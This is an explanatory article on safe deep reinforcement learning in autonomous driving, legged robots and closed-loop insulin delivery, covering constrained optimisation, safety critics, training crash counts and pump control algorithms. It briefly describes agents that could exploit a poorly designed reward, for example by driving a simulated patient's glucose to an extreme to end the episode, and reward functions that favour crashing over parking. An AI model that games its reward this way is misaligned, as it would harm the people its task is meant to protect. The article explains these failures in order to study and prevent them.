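# Safe deep reinforcement learning in driving, robotics and insulin delivery: why safety in deployment matters

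## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what does it mean for it to be safe?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions to take, and a neural network stores what it has learned. Researchers have applied it to driving, robots and insulin dosing, where one bad action can injure or kill. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues noted in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that standard algorithms mainly optimise task performance and give no assurance that the result will respect safety limits during or after learning. The field of safe reinforcement learning tries to provide that assurance. Researchers in the field use "safe" in several senses, and a program can be safe in one sense but not in another.

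### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the decision-maker and the environment is everything it acts on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual loop, in which the agent receives an observation and chooses an action at each time step. The environment then changes and returns a numerical reward. The agent learns to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single drive.

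Insulin dosing is one example. People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin. Too little of it leaves their blood glucose high, which damages health over the years, and too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to coma or death. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained agents to run an insulin pump from a glucose sensor, with no one announcing meals. The observation is the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses at five-minute intervals, 96 numbers in all. The action is the size of the next dose. The reward is the negative of a risk score, which *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) also uses and gives as

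$$\text{risk}(g) = 10 \cdot \left[3.5506 \cdot \left((\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

where $g$ is blood glucose in mg/dL. The score is lowest near 139 mg/dL and reaches 25 at both 70 and 280, so a fall of about 70 from the best level counts as much as a rise of about 140. Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, but found that the risk score worked best and led to less hypoglycaemia.

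In driving, the observation might be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the action might be a change of speed or lane, and an episode might be one trip. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) builds its reward from penalties for coming too close to obstacles, departing from a desired speed, changing lanes unnecessarily, and accelerating or braking unnecessarily. The designers choose a weight for each penalty, and the weight on speed largely determines how aggressively the car drives.

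### What the neural network adds

For a very small problem, the policy could be a table with one row for each observation. For the insulin pump, the table would be far too large. The sensor reports whole numbers from 40 to 400, so 48 readings allow more than $10^{122}$ different glucose histories, though a human body could never produce most of them. A neural network replaces the table with a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that, based on the agent's recent experience, should raise the reward. The trained network gives an answer for every possible observation, including those that never came up in training.

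Engineers cannot tell how the policy will behave by looking at its weights. Each weight affects the dose in many situations, and its effect depends on the other weights, so an engineer cannot look up a rule such as "give nothing below 70 mg/dL" anywhere in the network. Some facts, such as the largest possible dose, do follow from the design around the network. Fox and colleagues treated every negative output as "no insulin" and scaled the positive ones so that the largest five-minute dose roughly equals a normal mealtime dose for that patient. To find out when the network will give that dose, engineers have to run it on many observations or analyse it with mathematical tools.

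### Training and deployment

During training, trial and error is still changing the policy. During deployment, the policy acts on real roads, machines or patients for its intended purpose. Training can take place in a simulator or in the real world. Fox and colleagues worked entirely with 30 simulated patients and compared controllers over more than 2.1 million simulated hours, about 240 years. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. Training on real equipment avoids the simulator's errors, but mistakes have physical consequences, so some researchers work on safe exploration, which aims to let a policy try new actions during training without causing harm.

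Training and deployment are not always clearly separate. During training, the insulin agents sampled each dose from a probability distribution to try out alternatives. In testing they gave the average of that distribution, so the same weights produced somewhat different behaviour. Fox and colleagues also took networks trained on one simulated patient and adjusted them with data from another. If a manufacturer did this with a real patient, the patient would be using the product while it was still being trained on their data.

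### The constrained Markov decision process

Most work on safe reinforcement learning starts from one formal problem. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the actions available, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, which Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a second signal, the cost. The designers declare some event to be a safety violation, such as a collision or dangerously low glucose, attach a cost to it, and set a cost limit $d$. The form that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) give in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* is in substance

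$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formulation.

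The discount factor $\gamma$ matters for safety because it reduces the weight given to later harm. Fox and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for their reward. If designers applied the same factor to a cost at five-minute steps, an episode of hypoglycaemia one day ahead would carry about 5.5 per cent of the weight of one happening now, although it would harm the patient just as much.

The usual way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost and $d$ is the limit. After each round, it adds $J_C - d$, multiplied by a step size, to $\lambda$, but never lets $\lambda$ fall below zero. If the limit is 1, the current policy's cost is 3 per episode and the step size is 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by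 0.2, and the next round of training gives up more reward to reduce cost. Once the average cost falls below 1, $\lambda$ falls and training puts more weight on reward again. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for autonomous cars, describes the Lagrangian approach as the most common one for constrained reinforcement learning.

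The multiplier $\lambda$ reacts with a delay. Stooke and colleagues showed that the cost tends to overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, so training passes through many policies that break the limit before it settles. They damped the oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the current excess over the limit and to how fast the cost is changing. The multiplier is used only during training. The deployed network does not contain $\lambda$ or compare its own costs with the limit $d$. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) add in *Sauté RL* that a typical policy takes only the current state as input, so its actions do not depend on how much of the limit the episode has already used.

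### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several definitions of safety, some of them quite different from each other. Three are enough to classify most safety claims about cars, robots and insulin pumps.

| Meaning | Condition on an episode |
|---|---|
| Low average cost | Expected total cost is at most $d$ |
| Low probability of any violation | The chance of at least one violation is at most $\delta$, for example 0.001 |
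| No violation ever | The chance of a violation is zero |

A standard constrained Markov decision process limits the average cost per episode, so a policy can meet the limit and still occasionally cause serious harm. Suppose each episode is a day of insulin delivery, the cost is the number of minutes the patient spends with low glucose, and the limit is 1. A policy that causes one minute of low glucose every day meets this limit. So does a policy that causes none for 99 days and 100 minutes on the next, because its average is $(99 \times 0 + 1 \times 100)/100 = 1$. The constraint does not distinguish between the two policies.

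The stricter meanings do separate the two policies, but which one passes depends on what counts as a violation. If any low glucose counts and violations are allowed in at most 5 per cent of episodes, the steady policy fails because it has a violation every day, while the erratic one passes. The results reverse if only a cost above 1 counts and no violations are allowed.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the same problem with a policy that is optimal under an average limit. At each step, the agent either goes left, which adds one unit of reward and one of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. If the limit on average damage is 5, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Damage then averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes, since $(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33$. If damage must stay within 5 in every episode, the optimal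 policy goes left exactly five times and then goes right.

Mestres and colleagues point out that, with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on the average cost implies a limit on the probability of a violation, though the two are not equivalent. If every time step in an unsafe state adds a cost of 1, without discounting, the average cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode. That average is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so holding it to 0.01 keeps the chance of any violation at or below 1 per cent. But a policy that spends 50 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of violation and an average cost of 0.5. The average limit would therefore rule out some policies that the probability limit allows.

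"No violation ever" is the most attractive of the three and the hardest to achieve. Sootla and colleagues argue that a 0.99 probability of landing a plane safely may not be good enough, and that a car that keeps to its lane only "on average" could cause a catastrophe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the requirement as a probability of exactly 1 that the total cost stays within its threshold. To meet it, Sootla and colleagues add the remaining cost allowance to what the agent observes and, in theory, apply an infinite penalty once the allowance is gone. In practice, their algorithm has to use a large finite penalty, so it solves the strict problem only approximately.

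The strict requirement may also leave the agent with few or no actions it is allowed to take. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that absolute safety is impossible in many settings, and that forbidding every action with even a tiny chance of leading to a bad state may forbid most actions. A car in traffic, for example, always has some chance of a collision. For such systems, a realistic guarantee (a statement proved under stated assumptions) will usually be about how rare violations are.

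### Why a large penalty does not settle the matter

A simpler idea is to drop the separate cost and subtract a very large number from the reward whenever something terrible happens. This can work for a narrow purpose, such as stopping an agent from ending an episode early. In the insulin example, the risk score is never negative, so the reward is never positive, and an agent could do best by driving the patient's glucose to an extreme to end the episode. Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 whenever glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. This penalty is large enough because, with their discount factor, even an endless run at 10 mg/dL would lose only about 40,000. But it doesn't limit the time spent at 50 mg/dL, where only the ordinary risk score applies.

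In driving, the crash penalties that researchers chose were far too small. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) analysed nine published reward functions. Seven gave a higher total reward to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable. The human crash rates are rough estimates, and one of the nine functions came from a racing video game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

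This is because a penalty sets how many successful trips make up for one crash. If a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −100, driving beats parking whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11. Lowering that threshold to one in a million would require a penalty of about 10 million. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that heavy penalties can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves.

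Finding the right penalty weight may also be impossible. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a small mathematical example from outside reinforcement learning. The task is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible, for $x$ between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. If a penalty of $c$ times $\sin x$ replaces the limit, any $c$ below 1 gives 90 degrees, which ignores the limit, and any $c$ above 1 gives 0 degrees, which is needlessly strict. No value of $c$ gives 30 degrees. A Lagrange multiplier did find the answer, provided its updates were damped enough. Ramirez and colleagues also object that lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible decision that others can check and dispute. They concede that a limit met on the training data may still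 be exceeded on new data.

Penalties and multipliers both act during training. A shield is a component that checks each action while the agent runs and blocks, discourages or replaces unsafe ones, for instance with a fallback such as braking or suspending insulin. Alshiekh and colleagues stressed that a shield doesn't need access to the network's inner workings, but Heck and colleagues note that its protection holds only within the assumed model of the environment.

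## What do crashes cost while an agent is still learning?

A shield needs a model of what is dangerous. An agent that starts training without such a model has to learn what is dangerous from experience, including failures. Its network usually starts with random weights, so its first actions are close to random. Training makes a dangerous action rarer only after the agent has tried it, or something similar, and received a low reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) state in *Learning to be Safe* that an agent has to visit unsafe states to learn how to avoid them.

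An agent can fail thousands of times while it learns. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) counted how often a simulated off-road car rolled over during 250,000 training steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that reuses old experience, averaged 287 rollovers on flat ground and 363 on bumpy ground. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discards its data after each update, averaged about 2,750 on flat ground and 16,000 on bumpy ground, where the car rolled over about once every 16 steps.

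Crashes also continue after the agent has become fairly competent, because most algorithms maximise average reward and a rare crash hardly changes the average. Stachowicz and Levine examined one simulated rollover in which only one of the several networks predicting the car's future reward predicted a low value, and the average prediction stayed high.

### Falls, repairs and resets on real machines

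The largest crash count comes from *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, for which Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately flew a hobby drone into objects 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over about 40 flying hours. They used the camera images to train a network to judge whether the way ahead was clear. This was supervised learning with automatic labels and no reward, but the drone still had to crash to produce the data. In a corridor with glass doors, the trained drone flew an average of 27.9 metres before a collision, compared with 3.1 metres for a system that estimated distances from the image and 84 metres for human pilots. Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of a crash negligible because the drone's protective hull is cheap and easy to replace.

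Much of the harm from a walking robot's falls is lost time. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg. Each reset after a fall took more than 12 seconds, longer than the attempt before it. An earlier system had needed people to step in hundreds of times during one training run, often just to carry the robot back to its starting point. Ha and colleagues alternated between training forward and backward walking to keep the robot in its area, wrote a controller to make it stand up again, and constrained how far its body could tilt. On flat ground, two of three 1.5-hour runs needed no human help and the third needed two resets. On a soft mattress and on doormats, training took about five hours and still needed 20 to 30 manual resets.

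Automatic resets also cause problems. In the experiments for *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the software sometimes started a new episode before a person had finished setting the robot upright. Robots that shared a space also collided, and collisions became more likely as training went on.

Humanoid robots fall more easily, and the damage from a fall depends on how the robot is built. *ASAP* (2025) ran agile movements on Unitree G1 humanoids to collect data. Motors overheated, and two robots were "broken to some extent". *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) describes a lighter robot designed to survive impacts. It fell 38 times, on concrete and other surfaces, and had only two hardware failures, both from loose screws and glue. After most falls it was running again within 3 to 5 seconds. The robot was running its controller and not learning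 when it fell, but the damage and downtime from a fall during training would be about the same.

The real-world figures for cars come from small-scale vehicles. Stachowicz and Levine trained a one-tenth-scale car outdoors. It crashed four times while training with SAC, twice at more than 2 metres per second. It crashed twice with their own algorithm, RACER, both times at lower speeds. These counts are too small to give a reliable ratio. *FastRLAP* (2023) describes a similar car that learned from its camera and recovered from collisions without help.

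All of these machines are small enough that a crash mainly leads to a repair bill or a delay. Nobody could train a full-size car in traffic or an insulin controller on a patient this way.

### What simulation can replace

When an agent crashes in a simulator, researchers lose only the time it takes to restart the episode, and they can run many copies at once. But simulated crashes can replace real ones only if the simulator accurately models whatever determines whether an action fails. For a robot, this includes its mass, the friction under its feet, the strength of its motors and the delay before they respond. For a system that steers by camera, it also includes what obstacles look like.

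Some real-world conditions are hard to simulate. Ha and colleagues trained their robot on a mattress and doormats partly because memory foam and small crevices are difficult to model. *Berkeley Humanoid* lists motor behaviour near maximum torque and protection against overheating among the things its simulation still needed. Gandhi and colleagues argued that simulated images were adequate for empty corridors but much less so for cluttered rooms.

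A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies uncertain quantities such as friction between simulated runs so that the policy has to cope with a range of values. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robot Trains Robot* that a badly chosen range can make the policy too cautious or unable to adapt to real conditions. Another remedy is to measure the real robot and correct the simulator. The *ASAP* researchers were doing this when their robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints took more than 400 episodes even with a second simulator in place of the real robot, so on hardware they corrected only the four ankle joints.

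Real-world training is hardest to avoid when no good model exists or when one machine differs from the rest. Hu and colleagues dealt with both cases using a humanoid robot 56 cm tall that weighed 3.4 kg. They first trained a walking policy in 1,000 randomised simulations, giving it an extra input, a short list of numbers that described the physics of each simulation. On the real robot, they froze the policy and adjusted only that list. A robot arm held the humanoid by elastic ropes over a treadmill, gradually reduced its support, and lifted the humanoid back up when it tipped too far. Twenty minutes of this training doubled its walking speed. The same robot learned to swing from the ropes within 15 minutes. The ropes' motion was too hard to model, so this training used no simulation. Hu and colleagues suggest that industrial arms, some of which can lift 600 kg, could support full-size humanoids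 in the same way.

Damage can also change a machine. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) considers a six-legged robot that has lost a leg and has to learn to walk again with nobody to carry it back after each attempt.

Adapting an insulin controller to one patient is a similar problem, but a patient has no equivalent of the supporting arm or the reset. After a wrong dose, nobody can return the patient to their earlier state. Fox and colleagues adapted their controllers only to simulated patients, which can be reset.

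### The safety critic

When an agent has to do some of its training in the real world, safe exploration tries to make that training less destructive. Srinivasan and colleagues do this by moving most of the failures to a setting where they do little harm. The agent first practises an easier task, for example in a simulator or at low speed, and then learns the target task with some of its actions blocked. The designers supply only a signal $I(s)$, which is 1 if the agent has failed in state $s$, for instance by falling, and 0 otherwise, so they do not need to specify which actions are risky.

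A separate network, the safety critic, learns to predict failure. For an action $a$ in state $s$, it estimates

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is a discount factor. The value is 1 after a failure, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ one step before a certain failure, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}^2$ two steps before, and so on. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ to 0.7 and blocked actions that scored above 0.1. An accurate critic would then block an action that leads to certain failure in six steps, because $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$, but allow one that leads to certain failure in seven, because $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$.

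In the first phase, the policy proposes several actions at each step, and the algorithm discards those with a critic risk score above the threshold. It favours the remaining actions that score just below the threshold, so that the agent gathers data near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The critic trains mostly on recent episodes, in which the algorithm was already using its scores to filter actions. Training on all episodes would make the critic overestimate risk, because a safe action looks dangerous if an unsafe early policy crashed soon afterwards.

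In the second phase, the task changes and the filter stays on. The algorithm again samples several actions, removes those with predicted risk above the threshold, and picks one of the rest using the policy's probabilities. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. It also uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to propose fewer actions that the critic would block.

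Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold, but the proof needs strong assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exactly right.
- The data from the first phase cover every state and action that comes up in the second.
- A safe action is always available.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.

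The last assumption rules out small risks that recur at every step, which the filter would miss. Suppose a robot has a 4 per cent chance of falling at each step whatever it does. Every action then scores about 0.085, so the filter allows them all, yet the robot falls in about 71 per cent of 30-step episodes. Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not rely on these assumptions in their experiments.

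The experiments were all simulated. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1 per cent of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time in this second phase, roughly a third as often as with SAC alone. If that means 5 per cent of episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times over the phase's 500,000 steps. In the third task, a five-fingered hand learned to turn a cube. It dropped the cube less often with this method than with any of the alternatives, but became better at turning it with SAC.

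The first phase, in which the safety critic learns from failures before the task begins, matters a great deal. Stachowicz and Levine tested a critic without this phase, so it had to learn during the task. It reduced rollovers by only 15 per cent on flat ground and 27 per cent on bumpy ground. They note that Srinivasan and colleagues did not intend the critic to be used this way.

### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

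In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) learn a model of how the machine moves and use it to check each policy before running it. They aim to keep the expected cost within the limit $d$ in every training episode, including the first. This is safety in the "low average cost" sense, so a single episode can still go over the limit.

The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the next state and also gives a range of uncertainty around the prediction. The algorithm works as follows:

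1. Before training, draw $M$ different models of the machine, all consistent with what the designers already know.
2. At each episode, adjust any model that has fallen outside the range the data now support.
3. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward that stays within the cost limit, less a margin, in every one of the $M$ models. The policy must also visit states where the predictions are still uncertain enough to be worth learning about.
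4. Run that policy on the real machine, add the results to the data and repeat.
5. When no safe policy would teach the model enough, stop exploring and choose the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

Step 3 solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi,\mu_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi,f_n^m) \le d - \Delta \;\text{ for } m = 1,\dots,M \quad \text{and} \quad J_s(\pi,\mu_n) \ge d_\sigma$$

where $\mu_n$ is the average prediction at episode $n$, $f_n^m$ is the $m$-th sampled model, $\Delta$ is the margin, $J_s$ is the total uncertainty along the predicted path and $d_\sigma$ is the least uncertainty worth exploring.

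The proof of safety relies on drawing enough samples that at least one is probably very close to the real machine. If the policy is safe in all of them, it is safe in that one, and the margin covers the remaining difference. Vignola and colleagues show that the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ for a chosen $\delta$. They assume Gaussian noise, a known bound on how far the initial model can be from the truth, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. The designers therefore need a safe policy before the agent starts to learn. Vignola and colleagues also prove that the final policy is close to the best one that the algorithm can reach from the initial safe policies by small safe changes. If reaching a better policy would require passing through unsafe ones, the algorithm may never find it.

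The numbers that the proof requires are demanding. The margin is

$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest error allowed in the closest sample, $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the noise. Take 100 steps, four state variables, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1. For a margin of 1, one of the samples must then match the real machine to within 0.000005 everywhere. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments. To be 95 per cent sure that at least one of 30 is close enough, each would need about a one in ten chance of being that close. They say that far fewer samples than the theory requires were enough in practice.

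The method was tested in simulation on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five runs of each. It stayed within the cost limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. The main experiments used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover. One of the alternatives tested, which drew new samples after each episode, slightly exceeded the limit on the cart task.

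The hardware experiment used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a pile of tyres. Before training, a safe but mediocre policy drove the real car for 25,000 steps to collect data. Gaussian processes become too slow with this much data, so five neural networks replaced them, and according to the paper, this version does not inherit the guarantee. Safety was measured by the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15, which allows light contact with the tyres. The car then trained for 75 episodes, and the experiment was repeated three times. The energy loss stayed within the limit throughout, and the driving improved. A version that used only the average of the networks' predictions of energy loss lost more energy in collisions. The method still needs someone to reset the car between episodes.

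### What caution costs

In Stachowicz and Levine's simulated driving tests, the most cautious algorithm, RACER, was also one of the fastest, although one would expect a cautious agent to learn more slowly and end up with a worse policy. RACER evaluates an action by its worst predicted outcomes. It starts with a low speed limit, which rises as its networks' predictions about faster driving become less uncertain.

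| Algorithm | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| Safety critic without earlier training | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

Stachowicz and Levine suggest that fewer crashes make learning easier, because crashes are so extreme that they distort the network's predictions of reward. Real robots also lose less time to resets when they crash less. The rising speed limit prevented about a third of the remaining rollovers and reduced the final speed by less than 2 per cent, well within the variation between runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) reports a similar result for a physical model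 car, with 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and about the same driving performance.

Too much caution reduces performance. RACER did best when it considered roughly the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, and its speed fell sharply when it considered only the worst 5 per cent or less. On a simulated running robot, the safety critic without earlier training cut failures from 152 to 63, but the robot ended up a third slower than with SAC. Vignola and colleagues found that more networks kept the cost further below the limit and slightly lowered the reward.

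How well a method works also depends on the task. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, store the actions that got the agent out of danger and reuse them in similar situations. They compared nine algorithms on six simulated tasks. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had 15 to 70 per cent as many training failures as the worst algorithm on each task, and adding the stored actions reduced this to 4 to 41 per cent. An older method, which learns to avoid states that come shortly before a failure, had the fewest failures on two navigation tasks, with 10 and 14 per cent as many as the worst algorithm, but had 70 per cent as many on a third, where the obstacles moved.

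In hardware tests, robots that started with a good policy did best. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), a four-legged robot with a separate recovery policy learned a more efficient gait in 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" gait in 29, without falling. Learning to balance on two legs was harder, and the robot fell up to four times in 28 minutes.

Finding the right amount of caution can itself cause crashes. In simulations by Ha and colleagues, SAC fell more than 100 times while learning to walk, and their constrained version fell about 40 times. A fixed penalty for tilting did even better, but only after they had tried several values, and a penalty 100 times larger made the robot much worse at walking. On a real robot, testing each value would require a new training run, with its own falls. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore set their threshold and discount factor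 during the first phase, when failures do less harm.

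## What happens when an insulin dosing controller fails?

Many people with diabetes already use automated insulin pumps, so regulators have records of what happens to patients when part of a system fails. Reinforcement learning did not produce these pumps' dosing algorithms, but a learned policy would rely on the same sensors, pumps and insulin, and would face the same delays.

### The loop and its delays

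An automated insulin delivery system has three parts. A continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn under the skin, sends a reading every few minutes. An algorithm uses recent readings to choose a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. Later readings show the dose's effect, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop, or a hybrid closed loop if the user still has to tell the system about meals.

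An insulin dosing controller works with delayed glucose readings, and the insulin it delivers takes time to act. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, explain that the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose. The lag matters most when glucose is changing quickly, such as after a meal or during exercise. Rapid-acting insulin then takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (2026), the algorithms commonly adjust delivery every five minutes. At that rate, an algorithm makes 12 to 24 more decisions before a dose has its strongest effect.

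The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. If a dose was too large, the algorithm can only stop giving more, and the patient has to eat or drink something sugary to offset the excess.

### Too much insulin and too little

Too much insulin leads to hypoglycaemia, which deprives the brain of glucose. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, list the symptoms as drowsiness, tremors, confusion, loss of consciousness and seizures, and in severe cases coma or death. An overdose can become dangerous within a few hours. Patients who notice the early symptoms can eat something, but they may sleep through them.

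Too little insulin is also deadly in type 1 diabetes. Patients cannot survive without insulin from outside the body, according to *Reinforcement Learning: A Paradigm Shift in Personalized Blood Glucose Management for Diabetes* (2024). When insulin runs short, the body burns fat instead of glucose and produces acids called ketones. If these build up, they cause diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill without prompt treatment. Pumps hold only rapid-acting insulin, so the patient has no slow-acting reserve, and ketoacidosis can develop within hours if delivery is interrupted.

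### An overdose from repeated corrections

The delays make it easy for a simple controller to give too much. Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40. The controller correctly works out that it should give $(200-120)/40 = 2$ units. Thirty minutes later the insulin has barely begun to act and the sensor still shows almost 200, so the controller repeats the calculation and gives 2 more units. The total is now 4 units, which will lower glucose by 160:

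$$200 - 4 \times 40 = 40 \text{ mg/dL}$$

Researchers commonly count glucose readings below 54 mg/dL as severe. Glucose would fall below 70 once about 3.25 of the 4 units had acted, probably around three hours after the first dose. The actual low point could be somewhat higher than 40, because the liver releases glucose when levels fall, or lower if the patient exercises. A controller that repeated the calculation every five minutes would do far worse, giving about 14 units in the first half hour.

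To avoid this, the controller must track insulin that has not acted yet. If 1.9 of the first 2 units have not acted after 30 minutes, glucose will have fallen by only 4, to 196. Lowering it from there to 120 takes 1.9 units, exactly the amount still to act, so the correct second dose is zero.

A learned policy can do this only if its observation contains the necessary information. Fox and colleagues gave their agents four hours of past doses along with the glucose readings, but Zhao and colleagues gave their controller only the last hour of glucose readings. If those readings have stayed near 200, the policy has no direct way to distinguish a patient who received 2 units half an hour ago from one who received none, although the two need different doses.

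### The algorithms in marketed pumps

Zhao and colleagues write that the systems approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include two established methods, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control and model predictive control. A PID controller sets the dose from the error $e$, the difference between measured glucose and the target:

$$u(t) = K_P\, e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_D\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

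The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast glucose is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. The second term can cause the kind of overdose described above, because it keeps growing while glucose is high and the insulin has not yet acted. *Closed-loop therapy* describes the algorithm in Medtronic's MiniMed 780G as PID with insulin feedback, which reduces the dose to allow for insulin the pump has recently given.

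Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose. A simple version chooses the next $N$ doses by solving

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \;\sum_{k=1}^{N} (\hat{g}_k - g^*)^2 + \rho \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} u_k^2$$

where $\hat{g}_k$ is the forecast glucose at step $k$, $g^*$ is the target and $\rho$ sets how strongly the algorithm avoids large doses. The pump gives only the first dose, and the algorithm then solves the problem again with the next reading. The forecast includes the delayed effect of earlier doses, so this method avoids repeated corrections as long as the model fits the patient.

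CamAPS FX uses an adaptive form of model predictive control and changes the insulin rate every 8 to 12 minutes, according to *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*. The Omnipod 5 runs a predictive algorithm inside the pump, as *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®* describes. Tandem's Control-IQ+ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and can give correction doses automatically, according to Dexcom's *Connect with the Tandem Mobi system*. The iLet combines separate algorithms for background insulin, corrections and meals. Its users enter only a rough meal size, while users of the other systems have to enter the carbohydrates they eat.

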